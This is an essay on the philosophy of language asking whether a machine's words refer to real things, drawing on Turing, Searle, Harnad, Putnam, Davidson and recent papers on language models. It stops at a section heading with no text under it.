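# Testing from outside whether a machine's words refer to the same world as ours

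## The question, and the ideas it rests on

Whether a machine's words refer to the same things as ours is a question partly for the philosophy of language and partly for the study of artificial intelligence. It comes up whenever somebody judges a machine by talking to it. Suppose a tester types questions about apples to a system in another room and gets good answers, such as that apples grow on trees, that a Bramley is too sour for most people to eat raw, and that a cut apple goes brown because the air gets at it. If a person gave those answers, the tester would have no doubt that they were about apples, but a program could conceivably produce the sentence "apples grow on trees" even if nothing inside the program had anything to do with apples. What would the tester have to find out to be confident that the system uses "apple" to refer to apples?

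### Turing's test

The set-up comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, a judge converses by text with one or two hidden partners and tries to tell person from machine.

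The players type their answers because Turing wanted to separate their intellectual abilities from their physical ones. The interrogator may not see, touch or hear them, or demand practical demonstrations. For a question about reference, these restrictions matter more than any other rule of the game, because a tester can ask what an apple tastes like but cannot put one on the table and ask what it is.

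Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. That did not happen on time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest on Turing's model, came nowhere near this standard by the end of the century, though language models have since done far better. The entry separates the forecast from the test, which seems right because a tester can change the 70 per cent and the five minutes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that in 1952 Turing thought it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass the test without such limits, and that he took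 success in the game as sufficient but not necessary for thinking.

One passage of the 1950 paper bears directly on the apples. Turing imagines an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick might not mind the comparison, the machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing says examiners use this kind of questioning to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and it is good at detecting rote learning. But the machine could have learnt from reading how lines scan, who Mr Pickwick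 is and what people like to hear about themselves. The examination doesn't show whether its word "winter" has any connection with cold weather or only with other words.

### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who asks "Does it understand what it's saying?" may be asking any of three questions. Does the system mean anything by its words? If so, does it mean what we mean by them? Does it understand in some fuller sense, or feel anything, as it produces them?

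Two speakers can each mean something by a word without meaning the same thing, and this happens more often than one might expect, even among people. The American robin is a large thrush, while the English robin is a much smaller bird of another family. A woman in Boston and a man in Leeds could write to each other for some time about the robin on the lawn, its red breast and its taste for worms, without either suspecting that they meant different birds. They would find out if they discussed eggs, since the American bird lays blue ones and the English bird pale, speckled ones. A tester could misunderstand a machine in the same way, and might not find out as long as they discussed only what the two meanings have in common.

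The third question seems separable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone might hold that running a program can produce understanding without consciousness, or that a fancy robot might have the consciousness of a dog but no grasp of language. Turing did not think we had to solve the mysteries of consciousness before answering the question his game was about.

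Treating the three as one makes disagreements hard to interpret. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked researchers in natural-language processing whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. They presumably disagreed in part about what such models can do, but they may well also have disagreed about the meaning of "understand", which the question did not define.

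The subject here is the first two questions. The third comes in only where somebody's argument ties it to them.

### The vocabulary

A symbol is a mark or sound that a system can recognise by its form alone, such as the string of letters a-p-p-l-e. Syntax is the set of rules for combining and rearranging symbols according to their form. Anyone who speaks English can turn "The blick is on the dax" into "Is the blick on the dax?" without knowing what a blick is. Semantics is the relation between symbols and what they are about. For example, "apple" stands for one kind of fruit and "pear" for another, which nobody could learn from rules about word order.

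Reference is the part of semantics that connects a word with a thing or a kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reference* (2003) gives the example of the name "Barack Obama", which refers to a particular man. Similarly, "apple" refers to apples. Two speakers share reference when their words stand for the same things, as the correspondents in Boston and Leeds do for "worm" but not for "robin".

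A truth condition is what the world has to be like for a sentence to be true. "The apple is on the table" is true if and only if the apple in question is on the table. If "apple" referred to pears, the same sentence would be true in different circumstances, so a difference in reference can show up as a disagreement about facts. Some philosophers explain meaning in general through truth conditions. Williams (1998), in *Meaning and truth*, says that the work of the logician Alfred Tarski gives a good idea of how to state them for a wide range of expressions, though other expressions resist this treatment and some critics doubt that truth belongs at the centre of an account of meaning.

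The last term, interpretation, means an assignment of referents and meanings to a system's symbols by someone outside it. In the computer Turing's paper describes, the string 6809430217 can be an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302, with the final 17 standing for that kind of addition, or it can just be a large number. To choose between these readings, one has to look at what the rest of the machine does with the digits. Turing saw that mistakes also depend on interpretation. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may be working properly, and it has made a mistake only if its output means something.

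The American philosopher Donald Davidson criticized Turing's test in a 1990 essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). Put in these terms, his complaint was that the test can show that a machine has the syntax of a language right, but not whether it has a semantics, because the interrogator cannot see what in the shared world causes the machine's replies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Theories of Meaning* separates the question of what a symbol means from the question of which facts about its users give it that meaning. "*Pomme* means apple" answers only the first question. A tester can usually skip the second with a French speaker, because whatever gives human words their meanings also applies to a French speaker's words. The tester can't assume that it applies to a machine's words, and so needs at least a rough view of what sort of fact would make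 one of them a word for apples.

### The dictionary and the locked room

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in a 1990 paper. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up a character and find other characters, then look those up and find more. They might learn very well which strings go with which, but the dictionary would never connect any of them to a thing in the world, such as an apple. An adult might just manage the task, as scholars have deciphered dead languages, because an adult can match the patterns against a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. In Harnad's harder version, the learner has neither and must learn a first language from the dictionary alone. He asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not merely to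 the people who read its output. Grounding is the general word for whatever connects symbols to things in the world and not only to other symbols.

Harnad built on a thought experiment that Searle (1980) used in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* to challenge claims that computer programs already understood simple stories. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and English rules for matching characters by their shapes. He uses the rules to pass out characters in response to those that come in, and people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

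The best-known objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system (man, rules, scratch paper) understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. If someone insists that the man has two subsystems in his head, one for each language, Searle replies that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

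That last remark is about reference, and it is the part of the argument that matters most for the tester. Searle later set out his reasoning in premises: programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds. The room is meant to support the third premise. It relies heavily on intuition, as the philosopher Ned Block complained at the time, and another critic, Larry Hauser, objected that the man might be wrong in thinking he understands nothing. But the premise has some independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians who construct an artificial language first specify its symbols and rules, and have to supply a semantics separately if they want one.

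If the third premise is right, a program described purely as rules for handling shapes does not fix what its symbols are about. But a computer in use is also a physical object with a history, and some of its input comes, directly or indirectly, from apples. The third premise alone does not settle whether this could give its words reference.

If a system could use language as well as any human in every context and still not "really" understand, no test could detect what it lacked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack would make no difference to anything we use language for. This worry has some force against the third of the three questions but much less against the other two, because a mismatch in reference can have ordinary consequences, such as someone asking for apples and getting pears.

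### What a language model is

Searle was writing about programs whose rules programmers had written by hand. The systems that people now talk to are mostly built around language models, which are made differently. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. As Mitchell and Krakauer describe it, developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, including large parts of the web and collections of books, by hiding a piece of the text and having the network predict it. In most current chat systems, the hidden piece is whatever comes next. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After many repetitions, the network is a detailed statistical model of which words go with which, and it can write text by repeatedly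 predicting a continuation and adding it. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many current systems can also take in images, run searches and programs, and operate a computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.

A model trained only on text is in one respect like Harnad's dictionary learner, since it receives only symbols. The comparison is limited, because a dictionary contains definitions, whereas the web contains recipes, orchard diaries, price lists and complaints about bruised fruit, nearly all written by people who had encountered apples. A system that also receives photographs labelled "apple" is no longer confined to words, although photographs are not apples either. Turing had suggested, as one possible start, the more direct route of giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English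 as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them.

### A working sense of "the same world"

A usable standard is that two speakers are talking about the same world when their words pick out the same things well enough for each to learn from what the other says and act on it. Requiring a machine's words to match ours exactly would be too strict, because people's words don't match exactly either. Two greengrocers may disagree over whether a crab apple counts as an apple and still do business. Suppose a system reports that the apples in the north shed have gone soft, and the farmer goes there and finds soft apples. Suppose also that the farmer mentions that the Bramleys came in yesterday, and the system corrects its stock list for the right fruit. For these purposes, the farmer and the system share the word "apple".

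Two parties can meet this standard even if their senses and internal workings differ. A blind cook and a sighted one can talk about the same apples. Turing mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Two parties can also meet the standard for some words and purposes but not others. They might meet it for "apple" but not for "Bramley", or for "robin" when they are discussing worms but not when they are discussing eggs.

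## Can conversation alone show that a machine's words refer?

Writing about eggs could show the correspondents in Boston and Leeds that they meant different birds. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a partner whose conversation never goes wrong on any subject. He kept the setup of Turing's game but had the judge test whether the partner's words refer to the same things as ours. The partner passes if the judge cannot distinguish it from someone who certainly speaks the language and refers to the usual things. Putnam called this the Turing Test for Reference and thought it excellent in practice but not definitive, because a partner could conceivably pass without referring to anything.

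### The ant and the two machines

Putnam begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anyone. People who know Churchill's face can treat the track as a picture of him, but the ant did not make it represent him. The same would be true if the track happened to spell Churchill's name.

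He then describes a machine that wins the imitation game. Its program produces excellent English replies to whatever the judge types, but the typewriter is its only connection to the outside world. It has no eyes, ears or limbs, and the program could not use them if someone attached them. The machine can discuss the New England countryside but could not recognise an apple or a cow in front of it. If someone connected two such machines, they would go on conversing even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam sees no more reason to think that their talk of apples is about apples than that the ant's track is about Churchill.

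In Putnam's terms, the machine lacks language entry rules and language exit rules. An entry rule leads from experience to words, as when someone sees an apple and says "I see an apple." An exit rule leads from words to an action other than speaking, as when someone decides "I am going to buy some apples" and goes to the shop. Without either, he says, the machine's conversation is only "syntactic play".

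Putnam noticed one difference between the machine and the ant. The ant would have made the same track if Churchill had never lived, but the programmers would presumably have written a different program if apples had never existed. The machine's sentences are therefore causally linked to apples through the programmers' experience. He called this link too weak for reference, mainly because the finished machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if all apples ceased to exist.

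His argument has these steps:

1. The machine has no entry or exit rules.
2. Its talk about apples would continue unchanged if apples ceased to exist.
3. Words refer to things only if the speaker's use of the words is sensitive to those things.
4. So the machine's words do not refer to apples.
5. The machine passes the test all the same, so passing does not guarantee reference.

### Does a speaker need entry and exit rules?

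Putnam stipulates that his machine has no entry or exit rules. The same is roughly true of a language model that has learnt only from text and can only print more of it. It is less clearly true of a system that takes in photographs or places orders with a greengrocer. Putnam's verdict depends on whether the machine has these rules, but a judge who has only the conversation can't tell which kind of system is at the other end, because any of them could print "I see an apple."

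It is also doubtful whether every speaker needs such rules. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends out messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and remarks about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

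Izzy has no more contact with apples than Putnam's machine has. If his word "apple" refers to apples, a speaker can refer to them without having entry and exit rules for them. But the case doesn't settle whether the machine's words refer, because Izzy has a human brain and apparently wants to get out. Someone could hold that he refers because he has a mind, and that the machine has neither a mind nor a substitute for one.

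### Would the talk go on without the apples?

A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. If every apple vanished tonight, a model with no other source of information would still recommend Bramley apples for a pie tomorrow. A hermit who had not heard the news would do the same, and nobody would conclude that the hermit's word "apple" had never referred to anything. People also went on talking about Napoleon after he died. When something disappears, what people say about it changes only after a delay, and often only because somebody else has told them.

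Retraining and live search give machines a similar way of catching up. If apples vanished, growers, shopkeepers and journalists would write about it, and a model that developers trained on the new text would presumably speak of apples in the past tense. A system that searches the web before answering might find out within hours. Two systems of this kind would probably not carry on exactly as before if the rest of the world disappeared, if only because their searches would start to fail. (That would be a reaction to the loss of the web, admittedly, and not of apples in particular.)

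A chatbot's words might also come to refer through the judge's own messages, but this route is less dependable. Koch says in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that developers of most current models do not add users' prompts to the training data, so any reference a chatbot picked up from a user would be confined to that chat. Developers could change this policy.

So Putnam's claim that the talk would continue unchanged is true of a model that is never updated, but not of many systems now in use. These systems would still get news about apples mostly through people who had gone looking for apples, and that route could become less reliable. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's use of words changes once models' outputs feed back into it, and the same feedback could affect retraining. If most new text about apples came from other models, each generation could learn from the last about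 a fruit that no longer existed, as with Putnam's pair of machines but on a larger scale.

A model may also be insensitive to meaning in a way that retraining could not fix. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. Suppose the community's writings have the same statistical properties as ours. A model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same replies as a model trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model's outputs respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning, not to meaning itself.

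One of Putnam's own examples suggests that this does not rule out reference. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there would have said the same things about "water" as people here. Yet our word referred to H2O and theirs to XYZ, so two speakers can produce the same sentences and both refer, but to different things. A judge could not tell from the sentences alone which liquid they were about. Putnam's permutation argument goes further by reassigning the referents of words without changing which sentences are true.

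### Elms, beeches and borrowed reference

The claim that reference requires sensitivity is stronger than the principle philosophers usually associate with Putnam. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, his argument relies on a "causal constraint": a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The link through the programmers is a causal connection, so the disagreement is about what makes such a connection appropriate. Sensitivity can't be the answer for every word, because a prime number could not cease to exist.

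Putnam himself had given a good reason to doubt that it is the answer for trees. In *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), he said he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms. If he had called an elm a beech, he would have been wrong, which would not follow if the two words meant the same when he used them. He explained that ordinary speakers defer to experts. They use "elm" for whatever kind of tree the people who can recognise elms call by that name.

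Putnam said that the machine couldn't have recognised an apple if it had been in front of one, but he couldn't have recognised an elm either. He would also have gone on talking about elms if the last one had died without his hearing of it. He had seen plenty of trees and could have asked a forester, but the example still shows that an individual's use of a word doesn't have to be sensitive to the thing it refers to, as long as other people's use is and the individual stands in the right relation to them. This leaves open what that relation is and whether a machine can stand in it.

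Mandelkern and Linzen approach this question through the example of Luke, a student in a logic class. The only sentence he has read about Peano credits him with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this difference to the history of the word rather than to what Luke knows. He got "Peano" from a community whose use of the name goes back, from speaker to speaker, to Peano himself.

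This view belongs to a tradition called externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. It suggests a reply to the objection that a language model receives only strings of symbols, since those strings come with histories of use. Putnam's machine was connected to apples only through its programmers, whereas a modern model learns from millions of people who used "apple" to talk about apples.

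Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. They leave that question open, though they find that current chatbots look much more like Luke than like the ants. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that an inherited history may explain how a model's words are connected with earlier human use, but does not explain what makes that connection a case of reference.

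Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are less concerned about membership. They think existing theories of meaning are modelled too closely on humans and need adjusting before anyone applies them to machines. They propose that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received under that word in training, even if the system has no intentions or beliefs. If most of what went into the system under the name "Peano" came ultimately from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of the information is false.

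Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. The training text may have no main source for the name, or the main source may be a famous boxer. In the second case, a system that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. "Robin" raises a similar problem. If most of the text about robins came from America, the system would mean the same bird as the woman in Boston, and its advice to the man in Leeds would be about an American thrush. A defender of the proposal could try to sort the sources by context, since a page about pale, speckled eggs probably has an English robin as its source. But this would require more than counting which source contributed most.

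Using the proposal to judge a test raises a further problem. According to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, the book starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences, and tries to explain how they come to have them. That premise is a reasonable starting point for a theory of how machines could mean things, but a tester who is still trying to find out whether they do can't assume it.

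### Whether borrowing takes an intention

Saul Kripke, the American philosopher who did most to develop the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker, held that someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. Kripke said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not meet this condition, because he would have started a new use of the name. If Kripke is right, a causal path from Peano to a machine's output is not enough for the machine to refer to Peano. The machine would also have to intend to use the name with the same reference as other speakers.

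Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen, and adds an argument that history alone could not fix what a word refers to. The history of our word "water" can explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because H2O figures in that history and XYZ does not. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since every H2O molecule contains oxygen and every encounter with water that shaped the word's history was therefore an encounter with oxygen too. Appealing to chemists does not obviously help, because even they use "water" for different things in different experiments, depending on how much the isotopes matter. The same difficulty arises for apples, since people have rarely encountered an apple without also encountering apple skin.

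This is a serious objection to the idea that history by itself creates reference, but a weaker one to the idea that a machine could inherit reference. If people have somehow settled that "water" means H2O and not oxygen, a machine might inherit that meaning without having to settle it again. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if borrowing a word's reference did not require deference, but he doubts that models have such intentions.

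Whether a machine can meet Kripke's condition depends on how one reads it. Koch points out that it might require a speaker to intend to keep the name's reference, or only not to intend to change it. A machine without intentions would fail the first requirement but meet the second. Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, and still argues that they can inherit reference from their training text. Even on the weaker reading, the ants would not refer, because they didn't get the name from anybody.

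Mandelkern and Linzen consider a position in between, that a speaker has to intend to use words as the community does, but only in the undemanding sense in which small children do. Children can refer to things long before they can explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have even this minimal intention, but they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

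Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models fail the undemanding version too. In their example, Sita mistakes an object stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depends on her intention and not on the reading her listeners would find most natural. In their view, a model trained to predict text has no comparable intention, and it starts from the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about.

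The last point is weaker than it looks, because the network goes on to combine the numbers for each word with those for its neighbours, so its internal state for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Their more general argument, that nothing in the mechanism amounts to an intention, faces a familiar objection. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea observes that a description of neurons firing contains no intentions either, and yet people have them. Models may still lack intentions, but describing their parts is not enough to rule them out.

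The philosopher Samuel Wheeler instead looks for the intention in the system's designers. In *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), a reply to Koch, he denies that a model's use of names joins the human chains, but holds that its outputs can be meaningful and true because its designers built it to answer questions with true sentences. This is close to the link that Putnam dismissed as too weak. Their purpose may explain why a false answer counts as a fault, but the designers may never have thought about elms. The system's "elm" would then refer to elms only if their intention that it answer in English also gave its words the reference they have in English.

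A judge can't easily investigate any of this by conversation. If the judge asked, "Do you mean by 'apple' what other people mean?", a system that did would say yes, but so would one that had merely learnt how people answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the judge would tend not to notice if the system's words lacked meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, the reader assumes that it means the animal, because only then is the reply relevant and true. On their view, the reader supplies the meaning and can still learn something true from the reply.

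### How much a pass should change the judge's mind

If Putnam was right about his machine, passing does not logically guarantee reference, but it could still be good evidence of it. A positive medical test doesn't guarantee that the patient has the disease, but it can be very strong evidence if healthy people hardly ever test positive. Similarly, how strong the evidence from a pass is depends on how often partners whose words don't refer would pass.

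Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Suppose that a judge begins by thinking it as likely as not that a system's words refer, a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that referring systems pass 90 per cent of the time and that imitators whose words do not refer pass 80 per cent of the time. (The figures are only for illustration.) After a pass, the probability that the system's words refer is

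(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The judge has learnt almost nothing from this pass. A failure would have been more informative, lowering the probability to about 0.33. Ten independent passes would raise it to about 0.76, but the passes would hardly be independent, since whatever enabled an imitator to pass once would probably still be there the next time.

The calculation gives a very different result if accident is the only alternative to reference, as it is with the ant. Suppose that chance would produce a passable conversation one time in a million, which is far more often than it really would. The same pass would then raise the probability of reference from 0.5 to about 0.999999. Putnam thought that a partner whose words did not refer would be highly unlikely to pass. That was reasonable when only people could hold a conversation, but it is a much less safe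 assumption now that developers train systems on an enormous scale to continue text as people would.

A judge's conclusion also depends on her theory of reference. If she believes that a word's history is enough for it to refer, she will give reference a very high probability before the conversation starts, once she learns that the model was trained on English text. She won't treat a failure as strong evidence against reference, since Luke refers to Peano while getting the facts wrong. Someone persuaded by Hattiangadi and Schoubye might start at 0.01, and with the pass rates above, a pass would raise this only to about 0.011. The two could disagree almost as much after reading the same transcript as they did before.

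Better evidence would have to come from questions that referring systems answer well and imitators answer badly. If 90 per cent of referring systems and 20 per cent of imitators passed, a pass would raise the probability that a machine's words refer from 0.5 to about 0.82. But such questions are hard to find under Turing's rules, since a hidden person could not answer a question about an apple in front of the judge either.

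## What a tester gains by watching a machine act in a shared world

In his 1990 essay *Turing's Test*, Davidson agreed with Turing that a tester has to judge from the outside, using evidence that other people could also observe, but he objected that Turing let the tester observe too little. A tester who could watch the machine among apples, dogs and furniture would learn things about its words that she couldn't learn from a transcript. Davidson thought she would also need to know something about the machine's past.

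### Whose thought is it?

Davidson began by simplifying Turing's game, in which a machine's score depends on how often the judge mistakes it for the human partner. Even a pebble that never replied might do quite well, Davidson wrote, because the judge might take it for "an especially truculent woman". The score also depends on how clever the human partner is, and an object might be thinking even if nobody would ever mistake it for a person. Davidson therefore dropped the human partner. In his Modified Test, the judge questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking.

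Davidson accepted that if the object replies in good English, gives answers that fit the questions, and seems to know a lot about the world, this can't be an accident and thought must be responsible. But the judge can't tell whose thought it is. A person might be reading the questions and typing the answers, though the organisers could truthfully assure the judge that nobody is. The programmer is harder to rule out. Someone who knew about apples might have written a program that only connects words with other words. The judge would then be right to find meaning in the replies, but the programmer would have put it there, and the machine would mean nothing by them.

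We can often tell that people mean something without knowing what they mean. Anyone who hears two strangers speaking Finnish on a train assumes that they are saying something, because they are obviously people, and people learn words among the things the words refer to. A judge at a terminal isn't entitled to assume this about whatever is answering her. Davidson concluded that she can establish that it means something only by working out what it means. She therefore has to begin finding out whether a machine means what we mean before she can settle whether it means anything.

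The tester may still find the assumption hard to give up. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), a published exchange with two chatbots, Harnad remarks that our species had never before met anything except other humans that could converse like this, and so has "no cheater protections".

When we don't know a stranger's language, we can also watch what the stranger responds to. Turing's rules almost entirely exclude this too, but the judge and the machine can both observe the transcript. She can ask which word in her last question was misspelt and see whether the answer depends on what the transcript shows. This gives her some evidence about how the machine uses "word" and "question", but none about how it uses "apple". Davidson did not discuss this case, but it seems to fit his description of what a judge needs.

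### Triangulation

Davidson's remedy was to let the interrogator see the object. He wanted "a three-way interaction among object, interrogator, and a shared world", in which the interrogator could see how the object's words depended on things they could both perceive.

To see why he wanted three parties, suppose a robot is on its own and says "apple" whenever an apple rolls in front of it. The causes of its saying this include the apple, the light coming off the apple, the pattern the light makes on the robot's camera and, further back, the tree it grew on. These causes occur together every time, so nothing in the robot's behaviour picks out one of them as what the word is about.

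Davidson's solution, triangulation, takes its name from surveying. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes Davidson's comparison with a man bolted to the earth, who can tell an object's direction but not its distance. A surveyor who can move takes a second sighting from somewhere else, and the object is where the two lines cross. Suppose a tester joins the robot, and both say "apple" when the apple rolls by. The pattern on the camera causes only the robot's response and the pattern in the tester's eye causes only hers, but the apple causes both, so they are talking about the apple.

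Davidson thought the crossing of the two lines was part of what gives basic words their content, as well as a guide for testers. In his view, a creature that had never communicated with another therefore could not be thinking about anything in particular.

Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, distinguishes the distance problem from the aspect problem, and watching a machine act in a shared world helps more with the first. The distance problem is how far along the chain of causes the object of a response lies. Davidson thought that animals could solve it without language. Two lionesses who stalk a gazelle, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness, are reacting to the gazelle and not to events in their own eyes. The aspect problem is which feature of the thing at that distance matters. We can't tell from the hunt whether the lionesses are responding to a gazelle,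 to food or to something brown that runs.

On Verheggen's reading, only speakers can solve the aspect problem, because they can disagree about whether something is another case of the same thing and settle the disagreement in a way that isn't up to just one of them. If this is right, a tester should look especially closely at mistakes. Suppose the robot calls a quince an apple and the tester says it isn't one. If the robot then turned the quince over, noticed the down on its skin and got the next quince right, it would give her better evidence than if it named another ten apples correctly.

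Verheggen admits that the account is circular, because two speakers can settle together what their words are about only if we already think of them as speaking meaningfully. She does not consider the circle vicious, but she says the account gives only necessary conditions for meaning. So even if a machine took part in exchanges like the one about the quince, we could not be certain that it meant anything.

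Ludwig doubts that triangulation solves even the distance problem. Two people watching the television news make the same exclamation at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal that produced the picture, the broadcast from the studio, and the events in the news. The causal chains leading to the two viewers therefore share a series of causes instead of crossing at a single point. Repetition doesn't help, because the chains will share the same kinds of cause every night.

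Unlike the viewers, a tester can change one part of the chain and leave the rest much as it was. If she replaces the apple with a good photograph of it, the robot's camera will receive nearly the same light, but there will be no apple. If the robot says "apple", reaches out, finds the thing flat and takes the word back, she has good reason to think the word refers to the fruit and not to a pattern of light. This answers Ludwig only in part, because she can't vary everything. For example, she can't get apples that never had anything to do with apple trees. But the test rules out many of the candidates that a tester would worry about.

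### Five objects on a table

A small experiment shows how much this kind of evidence is worth. The tester puts a red apple, a pear, a lemon, a white mug and a wooden spoon on a table. She names one of them, and the robot points. She then shuffles the objects and names one again, six times in all, and the robot is right every time. A robot that pointed at random would have one chance in five on each trial, so its chance of getting all six right would be

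(1/5)^6 = 1/15,625 ≈ 0.00006.

Luck is therefore a very poor explanation, but the tester mainly wanted to know what the robot's word "apple" stands for. Suppose it stands for red things. The apple is the only red thing on the table, so the robot will point to it whenever she says "apple", just as it would if the word stood for apples. Both meanings predict the same choices with the same probability, so the result can't make either more probable relative to the other. If she began by thinking them equally likely, she should still think so after six thousand trials of this kind.

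She can separate them with one more trial, leaving the pear, the lemon and the spoon where they are and changing the other two objects.

| If the robot's "apple" stands for | Red apple and white mug | Green apple and red mug | Peeled apple and its red peel |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples | red apple | green apple | peeled apple |
| red things | red apple | red mug | peel |
| apple skin | red apple | green apple | peel |
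| parts still joined to an apple | red apple | green apple | peeled apple |

The green apple and the red mug show whether colour matters, and peeling an apple with a kitchen knife shows whether the skin does. The last row, however, matches the row for apples in every column, because anyone who points at an apple also points at some part still joined to it, and rearranging the fruit doesn't change that. Whether any evidence could separate two such meanings is the problem of the indeterminacy of reference.

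The missing rows are also a difficulty. The tester thought of colour and skin because people notice them. Ludwig argues that an interpreter always relies on her own sense of which things are alike, and has to assume that the creature she is interpreting shares it. This assumption is well founded for other human beings but isn't guaranteed for other possible thinkers, and he mentions animals that navigate by smell. He takes this to defeat Davidson's attempt to show that the observable causes of speech are enough to determine what it means.

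The project's failure doesn't stop a tester from using her own sense of which things are alike, but she needs to treat it as a guess about the robot's. A neural network might have learnt to sort fruit by some fine texture in the image that no person would pick out, and she can't design a trial to rule out a rival meaning she hasn't thought of. Probably the best she can do is use a wide variety of objects, in different lights and on different tables, and let someone else choose them. A rival meaning would then go undetected only if it picked out the same objects as "apple" in many situations that nobody had arranged to suit it.

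Pointing also tests very little of what we expect from someone who knows the word. In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson describes a computer from which travellers can learn that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. He denies that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. In his view, nothing can have one belief without a great many others. A robot that could point to apples but tell the tester nothing else about them would fail on the same grounds. Putnam's conversational machine, by contrast, could talk about apples at length but not recognise one. Pointing and talking are therefore much better evidence when the same system does both, and when what it says about the apple fits what it does with it.

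### Dogs, cogs and a flash of lightning

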